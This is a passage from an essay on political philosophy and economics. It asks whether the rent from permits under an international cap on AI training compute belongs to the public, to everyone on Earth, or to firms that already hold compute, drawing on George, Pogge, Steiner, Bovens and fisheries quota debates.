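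Georgists could answer that land ownership is also a legal creation. George traced Californian land titles back through Mexico and the Spanish crown to a pope who had divided up territory that nobody in Europe had seen. The history is good, but the reply is weak because the land existed before the law created titles to it.

They could also look for a natural resource behind the permit. The emissions essay does this with carbon, arguing that the atmosphere can safely absorb only so much greenhouse gas. It supposes that emissions passed that limit around 1950 and treats the remaining capacity as owned equally by everyone. Perhaps the world can likewise absorb only so much risky AI training, but the comparison seems strained. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and estimate the damage from another ton. Nobody knows how many computing operations the world can safely absorb, and a single reckless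 run could do more harm than a hundred careful ones. A regulator could demand more permits for riskier runs, as Christoph proposes, but it would be relying on its own judgement of the risk rather than dividing up a known natural stock.

A better reply is to concede that permits are not land. The public's claim to the rent may then be stronger, because public authorities created the permits, whereas a landowner can argue that the land existed before the state and that his family cleared it. Those who want a government to give away 60 valuable licences should have to justify it.

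Creating a right by law does not settle who should profit from it. Governments create patents, for example, and give them to inventors. George thought taxing patents and copyrights would be extremely unjust because they reward people for work they have done. The creation of a compute permit, by contrast, gives no reason to reward its holder. Existing firms will cite their investments and past use of compute, but those claims need separate treatment.

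George can also be quoted against the cap. He preferred to abolish most monopolies that came from bad laws, and someone who thinks a compute cap would do nothing for safety could reasonably reject it for the same reason. People who think the cap is necessary cannot abolish the monopoly without losing the protection. They can instead cite his remark that monopoly profit is already a tax on production, so a government that collects it only redirects money buyers would have to pay anyway.

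The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that permits are part of humanity's natural inheritance. It is much weaker against the claim that their value is public, because that claim can rest on the public origin of the rule. But the rule's public origin doesn't supply George's reason for giving each person an equal share.

### The objection that chips are produced

Engineers design chips, factories make them and investors pay for them, so chips are not a free gift of nature, and by George's own first premise they are private property. Some writers who compare compute to land overlook this. In *The Compute Estate*, vizierprime calls compute "the new ground" and says that, like an estate, it yields rent. But firms cannot make more land, whereas if compute becomes expensive in an uncapped market, they can build more of it, as they have been doing rapidly.

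A Georgist would reply by separating the chip from the permission to use it for training, much as George separated a house from its plot. The $80 million supply price belongs to whoever provided the compute, and only the $100 million for the permit is rent from the cap. If a dominant chipmaker or the owners of licensed data centres captured some of the permit's value, someone would have to estimate the two parts, as Paine did.

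The separation also works less well just after a cap on all uses begins, while surplus chips hold rental prices down and permit prices up. Of the $10.2 billion rent in the first year of the earlier example, $4.2 billion comes from the collapse in what owners earn from chips they paid for. It would be odd to describe this part of the rent as value that no producer had anything to do with, though a Georgist may be right that owning a chip has never guaranteed anyone a good price for it. The Georgist claim is strongest once the surplus chips have worn out and the permit price has settled at $100 million.

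### The objection that developers' skill creates the value

A permit would be worth nothing if nobody knew how to turn compute into a useful model. Developers can therefore argue that their skill created the demand the rent depends on, and that public ownership of the rent would confiscate the product of that skill.

Suppose a developer can make something worth $260 million from one unit of compute. The developer pays $80 million for the compute and $100 million for the permit, and keeps $80 million. A less able rival who can make only $185 million from a unit pays the same prices and keeps $5 million. The $75 million difference is the reward for greater ability, and the public takes none of it. George wanted this outcome. He wrote that once the public collected all rent, people would still have whatever advantage their industry, skill and intelligence gave them.

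The permit price also fits George's theory because it measures the value that a permit holder keeps from the next developer in line. The best project without a permit is worth just under $180 million and would need $80 million of compute, so its developer would pay almost $100 million for a permit. George saw land rent in much the same way, as the exact sum a holder should pay to satisfy everyone else's equal right to the land.

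The skilled developer might not find this very comforting, since the cap has halved what it keeps:

| | Pays for compute | Pays for permit | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $100m | none | $160m |
| Cap, with a free permit | $80m | none | $180m |
| Cap, with a permit bought from the public | $80m | $100m | $80m |

But the free permit would leave the developer $20 million better off than before the cap, though no more skilful. At least that $20 million looks like a windfall. The developer's skill does not give it title to the permit, and whether it should get back some of the other $80 million is a question about compensation for a change in the law.

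An improvement that spreads is a harder case for the Georgist. Suppose the developer finds a method that makes its unit worth $100 million more. While the method stays secret, permit prices do not change, so the developer keeps the whole gain. If every developer then learns it, the permit price rises from $100 million to $200 million, and the inventor keeps $80 million, the same as before the invention. The whole gain then goes to whoever owns the permits, whereas in an uncapped market the inventor would have kept $80 million of the $100 million gain even after everyone had the method, because suppliers would have provided more compute.

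George might say that a method known to everyone has become a shared asset, like the growth of a city. But someone had to discover it, and developers would have a strong incentive to keep such discoveries secret. Governments could respond by spending some of the rent on prizes for published research, including safety research. This would be a sensible use of public money, but the need to reward discovery does not justify letting firms keep the permit price, since most of that money would go to firms that had not made the discovery.

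### Georgist arguments about AI

Today's Georgists have mostly applied the theory to AI in general rather than to a compute cap, and some still want to tax actual land. In May 2026, a senior South Korean policymaker suggested paying an AI "dividend" out of taxes on booming chip companies. Dziedzicki (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say*, replied that the country should go further and tax the land under the factories. Santens, in *The Land Dividend*, considers a land tax with equal payments to everyone the best way to share the wealth that technology is concentrating. Such a tax might raise less than they hope. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reports an estimate that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and that this share may take a long time to grow much.

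Others extend the idea of rent to AI itself. The newsletter writer amade argues that the output of human-level AI would be largely rent, because it draws on centuries of common knowledge, legal privileges and public infrastructure. Vincent proposes that governments presume that a share of the value of any capable, profitable AI system comes from data the public produced, and suggests 50% as a starting point. Like Paine, Vincent picks a fraction because nobody can separate the common contribution from the private one. If either argument is right, the public has a claim on AI profits whether or not compute is capped.

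The writers who do discuss capped compute justify sharing the money on other grounds. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, citizens receive the proceeds of the permit sales. According to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the money supports people in a country where only 8% still have jobs by 2036–37. This argument from need would weaken if jobs survived, but a claim based on owning the rent would not.

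*Redistributive Policies* comes closest to analysing the rent from such permits. It treats the plan as a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income, and notes that firms would find this tax harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because they must buy the permits before they build. It focuses on inequality but takes no position on how much inequality society should accept. A Georgist would dispute the word "tax" because, on George's view, the public would be charging for something it already owned. In the invented market, the word is about one-fifth right, because suppliers bear only that share of the permit price.

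*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) suggests royalties on scarce compute access as one way to give the public a lasting income from AI, but its model covers what such income could pay for, not who has a right to it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess compute taxes on efficiency and equity. None of these writers applies George's argument to the rent from a compute cap, so for now the closest argument is in the essay on carbon permits.

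### Which public

If the argument works, the rent belongs to the public, but George's usual term for the public, "the community", could mean a city, a country or the whole species. His claim that everyone has an equal right to the earth gives no obvious reason to stop at a border. It also extends to future generations, since he denied that people living now could give away the rights of those born later. This suggests that a treaty should lease permits for a limited time rather than sell them permanently. Paine called his principle general but designed a separate national fund for each country. The emissions essay gives every person in the world the same number of carbon permits, and the philosophers Thomas Pogge and Hillel Steiner have also drawn global conclusions from the common ownership of resources.

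For compute, though, the equal right to nature is the weaker part of the case. The stronger part is that a public rule creates the value, which seems to entitle whichever public made the rule to the rent. That public might be every country that signs the treaty, or mainly the United States and China if the cap holds because of their agreement and their inspectors. Countries without a large data centre could answer that the rule binds them too, and that it rules out an AI industry they might otherwise have built. A rent of $60 billion a year, the middle figure in the earlier table of guesses, would come to about $175 per person if divided among Americans and about $7 if divided among everyone on Earth.

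## Testing the claim that everyone on Earth is owed a share

Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether a country may keep all the natural wealth in its territory. Several have concluded that everyone on Earth has a claim to some of it, but they disagree about how much, and about whether the money should go to everyone or only to the poor. They were writing about oil, land and minerals, but negotiators who wanted to share permit revenue worldwide would still have to borrow their arguments, because George was vague about where "the community" ends.

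### Pogge's minority stake

The best-known proposal comes from the German philosopher Thomas Pogge. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), he compares humanity to the owner of preferred stock, which pays a dividend but carries no vote. Each country would keep full control of its resources and could leave them in the ground, but it would pay a charge on the value of any it extracted, whether for use or for sale. The money would go towards ending severe poverty. Pogge first called this charge a tax and later the Global Resources Dividend, because he sees it as a return on resources the poor already partly own.

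Pogge suggests raising up to 1% of world product, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In 1994 that was about $270 billion a year. Oil then sold for about $18 a barrel, and a $2 charge per barrel would have raised a sixth of the total while adding about five cents to the price of a gallon of fuel. An updated version of *Eradicating Systemic Poverty* (Pogge, 2001) puts 1% at more than $450 billion for 2005 and estimates that lifting everyone above a poverty line of about $2 a day would have taken $330 billion a year. Progressive Britain's *Thomas Pogge's modest proposal* (2008), a review of his book *World Poverty and Human Rights*, puts the cost at one-seventieth of the resources of the richest billion people, which would go to the poorest 2.5 billion. Pogge argues that severe poverty is hard to excuse because it would be cheap to end.

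Poor countries' governments would receive the money if they used it well. Otherwise it could go to United Nations agencies, to charities or directly to poor people in cash. Pogge thinks this could work without a world government. If a country failed to pay, all the others would have to put duties on its trade until they had raised the missing sum plus their costs. He concedes that this would work only while the United States and the European Union complied. This is a bigger weakness for compute than for oil because the United States and China would owe the most and are also the hardest to punish.

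### Steiner's equal shares and Beitz's fair chance

Hillel Steiner, a left-libertarian philosopher, would collect much more than Pogge. Like George, he starts from the idea that people own themselves and their work, and that nobody made the earth. He concludes that each person is entitled to an equal share of the full value of natural resources. Pogge's flat charge applies when someone uses a resource, whereas Steiner's Global Fund collects the whole rental value from whoever owns it and pays it out equally to rich and poor (Casal 2011, *Global Taxes on Natural Resources*). *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (Steiner 2009) describes each person's entitlement as an unconditional capital grant.

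The shares have to be paid in money, because an eight-billionth of a training run is no use to anyone. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, argues that people who believe in equal rights to natural resources should be open to dividing up the monetary value of those resources.

The American political theorist Charles Beitz instead adapted a thought experiment by John Rawls in which representatives agree on rules without knowing whom they represent. In Beitz's version, they represent countries but don't know whether their own has any oil. He thought they would agree to redistribute resource wealth so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. Nobody deserves the advantage of being born in a resource-rich country. Pogge uses the same thought experiment to defend his charge. He argues that representatives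 who cared even slightly about living standards would accept it, because a given sum matters more to a poor country than to a rich one. Representatives who didn't know whether their country had an AI industry would presumably also refuse to give all the permits to the countries that had one.

If these theories covered permits, they would divide the $6 billion rent in the invented market very differently. Pogge's $2 charge per barrel of oil was about 11% of the price. At that rate, the charge on a $100 million permit would be about $11 million.

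| | Public takes from the $6bn | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Pogge | $0.7bn, at his rate for oil | The very poor |
| Steiner | $6bn | Everyone, equally |
| Beitz | Whatever a fair chance for each society requires | Societies with few resources |

Under Pogge's scheme, permit holders would therefore keep $5.3 billion. He accepts this kind of result because he wants a reform that governments might adopt, and he doesn't claim it would make the world fully just. Negotiators could not raise more by imposing both charges, because a developer who owed $11 million for using a permit would pay only $89 million to own it.

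### How far the money would go

A compute cap could not pay for Pogge's programme. World product is now very roughly $120 trillion a year, so his target of 1% is about $1.2 trillion, or 200 times the $6 billion in the invented market. That market was not meant to be realistic, but the middle guess for a real 40% cut, $60 billion, is still only a twentieth of the target. A rent of $300 billion, near the top of the range, would be a quarter of it. These figures assume that the public collects all of the rent, whereas at Pogge's rate it would collect less than $7 billion of the $60 billion.

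The sums look larger next to what governments now spend on aid. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There*, a plan for a world fund financed by taxes on wealth and income, puts combined spending on development aid and international organisations at less than 0.4% of world GDP. A $60 billion rent would be 0.05% of world GDP, enough to matter to aid agencies. The plan calls for an average of 8–10% of world GDP until 2060, far more than permits could raise.

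Pogge never expected a single resource to raise the whole amount, and permits would meet his tests for which resources to include. He wants to charge for uses that officials can easily monitor, with low collection costs and little effect on the price of necessities, and he prefers uses that the world has reason to discourage. If inspectors are already counting chips to enforce the cap, collecting a charge on them should cost little more.

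### Rawls on why countries are rich

Beitz and Pogge tried to extend Rawls's theory of justice to the whole world, and Rawls rejected the result. He thought a society's wealth depended mainly on its political culture and institutions and on how hard its people worked. His examples were Japan, which did well with few resources, and Argentina, which had plenty and still ran into serious difficulties. He held that rich countries had a duty to help poor ones build decent institutions, but only until those institutions were in place. If two countries start out equally rich, and one industrialises while the other prefers a quieter life, Rawls saw no reason to tax the first, decades later, for the benefit of the second. Many commentators found this inconsistent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, because the country someone is born in is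 as much an accident as the class they are born into.

Pogge's main reply is that bad institutions also have foreign causes. Until recently, most rich countries let their firms bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes. International rules also let anyone who holds power in a country borrow in its name and sell its resources. This is a good answer to the claim that poverty has only domestic causes. It is weaker support for a charge on resources as the remedy, since governments could change the rules on bribery and borrowing instead.

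Much of this dispute doesn't matter for permits. Rawls doubted that oil makes countries rich, but a permit plainly makes its holder richer, and the gain comes from an international rule rather than anyone's thrift. Another of his ideas is a bigger problem for believers in equal shares. He expected larger peoples to contribute more to cooperative organisations and receive proportionately more from them, with corrections if the effects proved unjustified. America and China could cite this to claim most of the rent, arguing that they would be giving up most of the training.

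### Who would pay

Hayward (2005), in *Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend*, argues for a different tax, partly because Pogge's charge might not relieve poverty. According to a reader's summary posted under the same title in 2021, Hayward objects that a poor country with mines would pay the charge while a rich country without them would not. Pogge answers that rich consumers would bear most of the cost through higher prices, but poor people buy manufactured goods too. Hayward would charge each country for the "ecological space" it uses per person, measured by its pollution. That would put the cost on the people who benefit most from resources, wherever the resources came from.

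The objection is serious for oil but weak against a charge on permits. The developers who use the compute would pay the charge, and they are mostly in rich countries or China. The charge would not raise prices, because the treaty fixes the number of permits. The cap itself does raise the cost of training, and some of that increase could be passed on to people in poor countries who use AI, even if all the rent went to American shareholders.

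Casal objects that Pogge's charge has a flat rate and applies only to using a resource, not to owning one. Her alternative, the Global Share, could tax either use or ownership, at rates that rise where possible, and would give priority to people who are worse off. Casal, Pogge and Steiner debate their proposals in a joint book, *Un reparto más justo del planeta* (2016). Roberto Gargarella reports in the prologue that Casal and Pogge both think Steiner's plan would leave poor landowners afraid of a bill they couldn't pay. Steiner finds the other two too pragmatic.

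Casal's point about ownership matters more for permits than for oil. If Saudi Arabia leaves oil in the ground, the climate benefits and nobody minds that it pays nothing. A large developer might buy permits and leave them idle to keep its rivals from training, and a charge on use would not apply to those permits. Some people would welcome less training overall, but the developer would have gained market power for only the price of the permits. A charge for holding permits would prevent this. Higher rates for large holders might also help, though a firm could try to avoid them by spreading its permits among subsidiaries. The worry about poor landowners hardly applies here, since a developer that can't afford to keep its permits can sell them.

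### From oil to permits

All of these schemes would therefore work at least as well for permits as for oil, but the reasons behind them are harder to apply to permits. Steiner's claim covers things that nobody made, and governments make permits. Training does use natural resources, such as water, minerals and fuel for power stations, and a global fund could charge for those. But they account for only part of the $80 million it costs to supply a unit of compute, and the fund would still have no right to the $100 million paid for the permit.

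People can believe that humanity owns the earth without believing that everyone is entitled to an equal share of its value. The philosopher Mathias Risse holds that common ownership works more like a right to use a village common. Each co-owner must have the opportunity to meet basic needs from what the earth provides, and others may not appropriate resources in a way that removes it. Someone whose needs are secure has no further claim on the profits. On this view, most people would have no claim to permit revenue even if permits counted as natural resources, because hardly anyone needs to train an advanced AI model to meet basic needs. They might have a claim to something made with AI, such as a medicine, if they could not meet a basic need without it.

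Pogge has two other arguments that don't depend on nature. One is that rich countries impose a global economic order that keeps many people in severe poverty when a workable alternative exists. The other is that today's inequalities grew out of conquest, slavery and colonial rule. Either could justify sending permit revenue to the poor, but either could also justify sending them almost any other revenue. Pogge says he built his proposal around resources because the other two arguments would support nearly any reform that helped.

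The compute rent has one advantage over other sources of money, which is that nobody has a strong moral claim to a permit the treaty hasn't yet created, except perhaps firms that invested before the cap. Shmuel Nili, a political theorist, suggests asking whether rich people really have such a claim to what a global reform would take from them. People can say they do when the reform would take from a salary they have earned. Beitz made a similar remark about the sea and outer space. He wrote that regulating them would require countries to cooperate, and that cooperation would create new wealth to which no country had a prior claim. The comparison with a compute cap is good but not perfect, because data centres, unlike satellites, stand on a country's territory.

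### A claim based on being shut out

Perhaps the cap itself gives everyone a claim. Before the treaty, anyone who could pay for compute was free to train. Afterwards nobody may train without a permit, and a permit is worth $100 million only because everyone without one is barred from training. The people who are barred can fairly ask what they get for accepting the rule. This argument doesn't require compute to be a natural resource, and it explains that the claim is worldwide because the prohibition is.

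The claim that everyone on Earth is owed a share has the same structure as Pogge's argument about resources, which he traces to John Locke. Locke allowed people to take land from the common stock if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Pogge replaces this condition with a rule that people may take as much as they like but must share some of the benefit with those they exclude. Under a cap of 60 units, a developer who uses a permit doesn't leave as good for the 61st applicant.

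Pogge sketched a bargain of this kind in 1994. He was worried about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and wanted dangerous technologies under international control. Rich countries would stop treating their wealth as theirs alone. In return, other countries would give up the right to develop for themselves every technology that the rich countries already had. If the bargain covered advanced AI instead of weapons, it would be very close to a compute cap with shared rents.

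Campaigners have made a similar proposal for carbon. Tax Justice Network's *Carbon tax for global justice* (2023) argues that ordinary carbon taxes leave the money with the governments of polluting countries, while countries that pollute little get practically nothing. Its "cap and share" plan would charge for fossil fuels at source and put the money in an international fund for the people of the world. A compute cap would have the same problem as ordinary carbon taxes if each government kept the revenue from permits used on its own territory, because a few countries would collect nearly all of it.

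This argument has the same problem as George's. Most people were never going to train a model, so they lose very little from the ban. If the payments are meant to compensate people for losses, firms have a much larger claim than the public does. The argument works better as a case for sharing a gain, because a permit holder who keeps the full $100 million profits from other people's compliance and gives them nothing in return.

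The argument could also apply too broadly. Governments forbid almost everyone to own plutonium, yet few people think nuclear power companies owe the world a dividend for it. But a company can usually get a nuclear licence by meeting the safety standards, and the licence alone doesn't guarantee it an unusual profit. Under a compute cap, a developer could be just as careful as the permit holders and still be excluded because the permits had run out. So the claim holds only when a rule admits fewer people than are qualified. That would also cover taxi licences and fishing quotas, which Georgists, at least, would happily accept.

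### Whether safety is payment enough

A defender of free permits can reply that the people shut out already get something very valuable. If the cap prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including people who could never have trained a model.

At its most extreme, this reply meets even Locke's strictest condition. As Pogge reads him, people may replace the "enough, and as good" rule only if everyone will be better off under the new rules than anyone would have been under the old. If uncapped training would have killed everybody, a cap satisfies this condition without any payment, since the poorest survivor is better off than the richest person would have been without the cap.

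Greater safety justifies having the cap, but it doesn't justify letting permit holders keep the rent, because they get the safety too. Suppose the cap makes everyone safer by an amount they each value at $100. If governments give the permits away, the permit holders' owners also get a share of $6 billion in rent. If the public collects the rent instead, everyone is just as safe, so safety is no reason to give the permits away. Similarly, if a city closed its centre to all but 60 vans to prevent accidents, the safer streets would justify the ban but not giving the 60 passes to the mayor's friends.

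The reply is stronger if there would be no cap without the free permits. If powerful governments would refuse to sign unless their firms received the rent, people could have safety without a dividend or neither. Those who would get no money should then probably still want the treaty. But this supports giving away only as many permits as it takes to get agreement. If suppliers were the only group that could block the treaty, and they would drop their opposition once they were no worse off, 16 of the 60 permits would be enough. The other 44 would still be worth $4.4 billion.

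People also don't all gain the same safety from the cap. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is small will see the cap as a sacrifice with little benefit, and so might a patient waiting for a treatment that faster progress would have brought. If they are wrong about the danger, they benefit without knowing it. But negotiators can't assume that every government shares their estimate of the risk, and a government that thinks the risk is small is unlikely to accept safety as compensation.

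Countries bargained over much the same thing with nuclear weapons. Those that promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire them stood to gain a safer world, but still insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. They evidently did not regard safety alone as a fair exchange for their promise. The precedent is limited, however, because they received no share of anyone's profits.

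### Equal shares or unequal ones

The argument from exclusion therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give the whole rent to a few firms or countries. It is a weaker argument for paying everyone the same. Equal shares are a natural starting point because the law would shut everyone out equally, but India and France would be giving up a real chance of building their own leading models, and Tuvalu would not. A treaty could reasonably pay India and France more.

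It could also pay more to the poor. Armstrong, in *Natural Resources*, argues that the proceeds of a global resource tax should go towards reducing inequality in general, rather than giving each person the same benefit from resources. That seems even more sensible for a rent this small, since $6 billion divided equally is less than a dollar per person. But the poor would get more because they need it more, not because the cap had wronged them more than anyone else.

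Bargaining power would probably work against giving everyone a share. A Gulf state with cheap energy could threaten to host data centres outside the treaty, and might win a large payment for agreeing not to. Chad could not make that threat, even though the cap would restrict its citizens just as much.

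## Testing the claims of firms that already hold compute

A company that had just spent $5 billion on chips would lose something if a treaty capped AI training. It could ask to keep its chips, to be compensated for its losses, and to receive free permits, which carry the scarcity rent. Firms have an incentive to present these claims as a package, but a good argument for one may not support another.

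### Chips, losses and rent

Suppose a firm in the invented market supplied 10 of the 100 units that developers used before the cap. It paid for its chips and owns them. Under a cap on training, it could still rent them out, sell them or use them to serve customers. But owning a machine doesn't give the owner a right to every use of it. A haulier who owns a lorry still needs a licence to carry explosives in it. So the firm's ownership of its chips doesn't settle whether it may train without a permit, let alone who should get the money from selling the permits.

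Compensation depends on how much the firm loses and whether it could reasonably have relied on the old rules. At a cap of 60 units, suppliers lose $1.6 billion a year in the long run, so a typical firm with a tenth of the market loses $160 million. The firm invested when training was legal, and everyone gets the extra safety, so it seems unfair for a few firms to bear so much of the cost. This is a respectable argument, but AI firms had more warning than most. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so those companies could hardly call a limit on training unexpected.

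If governments hand out the 60 permits in proportion to past supply, the firm gets six, worth $600 million a year. Its losses justify $160 million of that and its ownership of the chips justifies none, so it needs another argument for the remaining $440 million.

A rule based on past training would give nothing to some firms that lose from a cap. A chipmaker would lose orders but may never have trained a large model. A start-up might have signed a ten-year lease on a data centre and not yet trained anything. If these firms deserve compensation, governments can pay it in cash without giving anyone a permit.

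### The first users

The best argument that early users own some of the rent comes from the philosopher Luc Bovens. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens 2011) sets out to give a moral case for grandfathering carbon dioxide emissions. Another philosopher, Simon Caney, had recently written that, as far as he knew, nobody in moral and political philosophy defended grandfathering. People who accepted it did so as a concession to powerful countries, which Bovens compares to negotiating with the Mafia.

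Bovens starts, like Locke, with land that nobody owns or uses. Some people fence off and work large plots, some take small ones, and others prefer to work for wages. Nobody takes more than they can use, and at first nobody is worse off. The fencing stops when more of it would start to harm others. People now own very unequal amounts of land, but he thinks they acquired it fairly. He then tells the same story about the atmosphere. The first factories harmed nobody, because the air could absorb what they emitted. As emissions neared the harmful level, governments could have closed the commons, let existing users carry on as before and made newcomers buy emission rights from them.

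One difference between farmland and the atmosphere is that nobody can fence the air. Bovens responds that people who fish in a lake acquire a claim to part of its yield, and because fish move about, a quota expresses that claim better than a fence would. Another difference is that a country's emissions don't directly stop other countries from emitting, but instead harm places such as Tuvalu through flooding. Bovens compares this to farms that spoil the countryside for people in a nearby city. The city might reasonably forbid new farms, but it would hardly divide up the existing ones equally. Both answers apply fairly well to compute, because nobody can fence off a share of the risky training the world can tolerate, and a dangerous run would harm the public as well as other developers.

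Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Bovens would respect only the investments people made before emissions became harmful, whether or not anyone knew about the harm. He doesn't know when that was, but he suggests that today's inequalities between countries had roughly taken shape by then. Compute has grown much faster. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so if training became dangerous at the start of that year, about two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of it came too late to support a claim. Existing firms would have their strongest claim under a cap that began just before training started to put the public at risk.

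Bovens also doesn't think early users may keep their shares for ever. He describes a lake that becomes crowded with pleasure boats, where the authorities license the existing boats and no others. He sees little wrong with this, because people who miss out can try to buy a licence, find another lake or take up another hobby. But if governments had frozen emissions in the same way in 1960, they would have kept poor countries poor, and he thinks nobody would have accepted it.

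He explains the difference with an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Several people own wells in a desert, and all but one run dry. Nozick thought the remaining owner could not charge whatever he liked if he had been lucky, though perhaps he could if his well had survived because he looked after it. Bovens concludes that owners can lose a claim when keeping it does others serious harm. Good management is a partial defence, but it weakens over the generations, and he doubts it would help an idle heir. For carbon, he arrives at shares that start very unequal and steadily converge. Along the way, negotiators would weigh past investment against poverty, waste and the pollution that rich countries produced after emissions had passed the safe limit.

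Whether compute is more like boating or industry depends on what AI turns out to do. Exclusion seems bearable if a country whose firms cannot train models can still buy AI services from firms that can. It would seem much worse if countries' wealth and security depend on the newest models. Developers who tell investors that AI will transform the world economy are in a weak position to argue that exclusion matters as little as not having a boat. They also resemble Nozick's lucky well owner, because their permits would get their value from government limits on other firms' compute.

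Bovens mostly wants to protect investment. That is a good reason to let a firm keep using what it built, or to compensate it if it can't, but a much weaker reason to give it free permits that it can sell for $100 million each. Rudolf Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argues that the Lockean defence fails and offers one based on luck instead. If the bad luck is having built a business around something that later proved harmful, this too seems to be an argument for compensation.

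### Whether free permits encourage investment

In *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2010) focus more on what people do with the rent than on who deserves it. They argue that rent depends on people finding fish, improving boats and developing the market, rather than being a fixed gift of nature, so a government can do damage by collecting it. They expect fishers who keep the rent to do more of this work, because it pays better, they can fund it from their own earnings, and they have more reason to cooperate.

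Their formal model deals with the cost of money. A firm with wealth W pays A for its quota at an auction, which leaves it with W − A. Lenders charge poorer firms more, since they are more likely to default, so each extra dollar of research now costs the firm more. It keeps spending on research until

C′(i, W) = F′(i) × π/r

Here i is the amount of research, C′ is the cost of a little more research, F′ is the resulting gain in productivity, π is yearly profit before that gain and r is the interest rate. The right-hand side is the value of the improvement over all future years. Paying for the quota raises the left-hand side, so the firm does less research. The model has a single auction, which discourages research the least. If the government held repeated auctions, firms would also expect it to take the gains from their future improvements.

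Evidence from fisheries shows that secure rights can work much better than a free-for-all, but not that rights given away work better than rights that are sold. New Zealand introduced abalone quotas in 1986. Between 1988 and 1993, the price of a tonne of quota rose from about NZ$33,000 to NZ$320,000, while divers brought in specialised boats and began farming abalone. In Alaska, a salmon cooperative that ran from 2002 to 2004 actively fished only about a quarter of its members' permits, made the season 48% longer and raised the fishery's rents by at least 25%. But a New Zealand diver who had bought his quota would have had the same reason to look after the abalone as one who got it free. Anderson and colleagues admit they had no data on comparable fisheries that allocated rights in different ways.

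Their argument about money fits AI badly, though it may still be right for fishing, where most firms are small and banks know little about them. By their own account, losing wealth matters less to a large, diversified company such as Google. Start-ups are the AI firms most like small fishing businesses, but a rule based on past use would give them few permits or none.

A bigger problem is that the cap would be meant to discourage further investment in training capacity. If free permits made it cheaper for firms to buy chips, the likely results would be idle chips and more pressure to cheat or raise the limit. Research into better algorithms would let firms do more with each permit, which could defeat the purpose of the cap. Safety research is worth encouraging, but governments could pay for it directly rather than enrich AI companies in the hope that they will fund it.

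Grandfathering can also do damage before a cap begins. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* examines unregulated firms that expect a permit market, and finds that welfare is lowest when they expect free permits based on past use. The invented market shows why. If governments share out 60 permits in proportion to earlier use of 100 units, each extra unit a small developer uses beforehand brings it about 0.6 of a permit, worth nearly $60 million a year. The unit costs $100 million, so even a useless training run would pay for itself within two years of the cap's start. Governments could avoid this by counting only use before negotiations began, provided that firms believed them and hadn't already anticipated the cap.

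### Fish that already had an owner

The legal and economic case against giving away fishing rights also applies to compute permits. In *Property and Fisheries for the Twenty-First Century*, Macinko and Bromley (2004) argue that American fisheries have had an owner since 1976, when the United States claimed control of the fish within 200 miles of its coast. They therefore reject the usual account, in which fisheries decline because nobody owns them and private quotas supply the missing owner. Nobody owns a particular cod until they catch it, but the public can still own the fishery, in the sense of controlling the income from it. The government treats radio frequencies in much the same way.

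Macinko and Bromley also have a simpler explanation of why quotas work. A boat that knows its share in advance can take its time instead of racing to catch fish before the others do. To show that property has little to do with it, they imagine two quota holders, Smith and Jones. Smith can't complain that Jones is catching Smith's fish, because no particular fish are his. He also can't complain that Jones is in his spot or fishing in his time, because he only has permission to catch a certain amount.

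If that is right, holders don't need permanent rights, let alone free ones. Many holders already lease their quota to others for a season or even a single trip, and the fisheries still function. Alaska's programme for poor coastal communities depends on such leases, under which fishing companies pay the communities a royalty. Macinko and Bromley think companies could pay royalties to the public in the same way. They say free, permanent allocations are needed only if the purpose is to make the first recipients wealthy.

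Bromley (2009), in *Abdicating Responsibility*, turns this idea into a scheme in which firms would bid a percentage of their future sales for fishing permits lasting perhaps five or ten years. They would pay after landing the fish, so a small firm would not need a large sum up front, which partly answers the worry about credit. New firms could bid whenever permits expired. Bromley notes that quotas are already revocable permits under American law, and that holders are not entitled to compensation if the government withdraws them.

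He also disputes a well-known finding by Costello, Gaines and Lynham that catch shares prevented fisheries from collapsing. All 121 fisheries with catch shares necessarily also had a limit on the total catch, so the limit may have prevented the collapses instead. Economists who replied to *Abdicating Responsibility* in the same journal defended quotas and accused Bromley of caricaturing their field, but they conceded that permanent, tradable rights were desirable rather than essential, and that many fisheries did well without them.

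The point about how quotas work is more useful for compute than the point about ownership. The cap would provide the safety and permits would determine who may train, and charging for the permits would weaken neither. The ownership point is harder to apply. The United States had already claimed its fish, but no government had claimed the world's training capacity before the treaty, so the treaty would have to establish that claim.

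### The power to block a cap

Firms could drop the moral arguments and say that there will be no cap unless they benefit from it. Experience with fisheries gives this argument some support. Anderson and colleagues name disagreement over who gets the rights as one of the main obstacles to reform, and say that existing fishers usually receive them. In Choices' *An International View on Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, economists from New Zealand and Norway reply to Bromley that powerful fishing lobbies can decide whether a policy succeeds. Free quotas, which Bromley calls a form of bribery, may have made fishers more willing to accept strict catch limits.

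Buying off firms that could block a cap is sometimes worth it, but their power to block it doesn't give them a right to the rent. As with governments that might refuse to sign, that power justifies paying only what it takes to get their agreement. Governments also shouldn't pay indefinitely if they mainly need the firms' support at the start. Free permits for a few years might win that support as well as permanent ones would, and would leave the firms with less money to fight later changes.

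### Iceland's quotas

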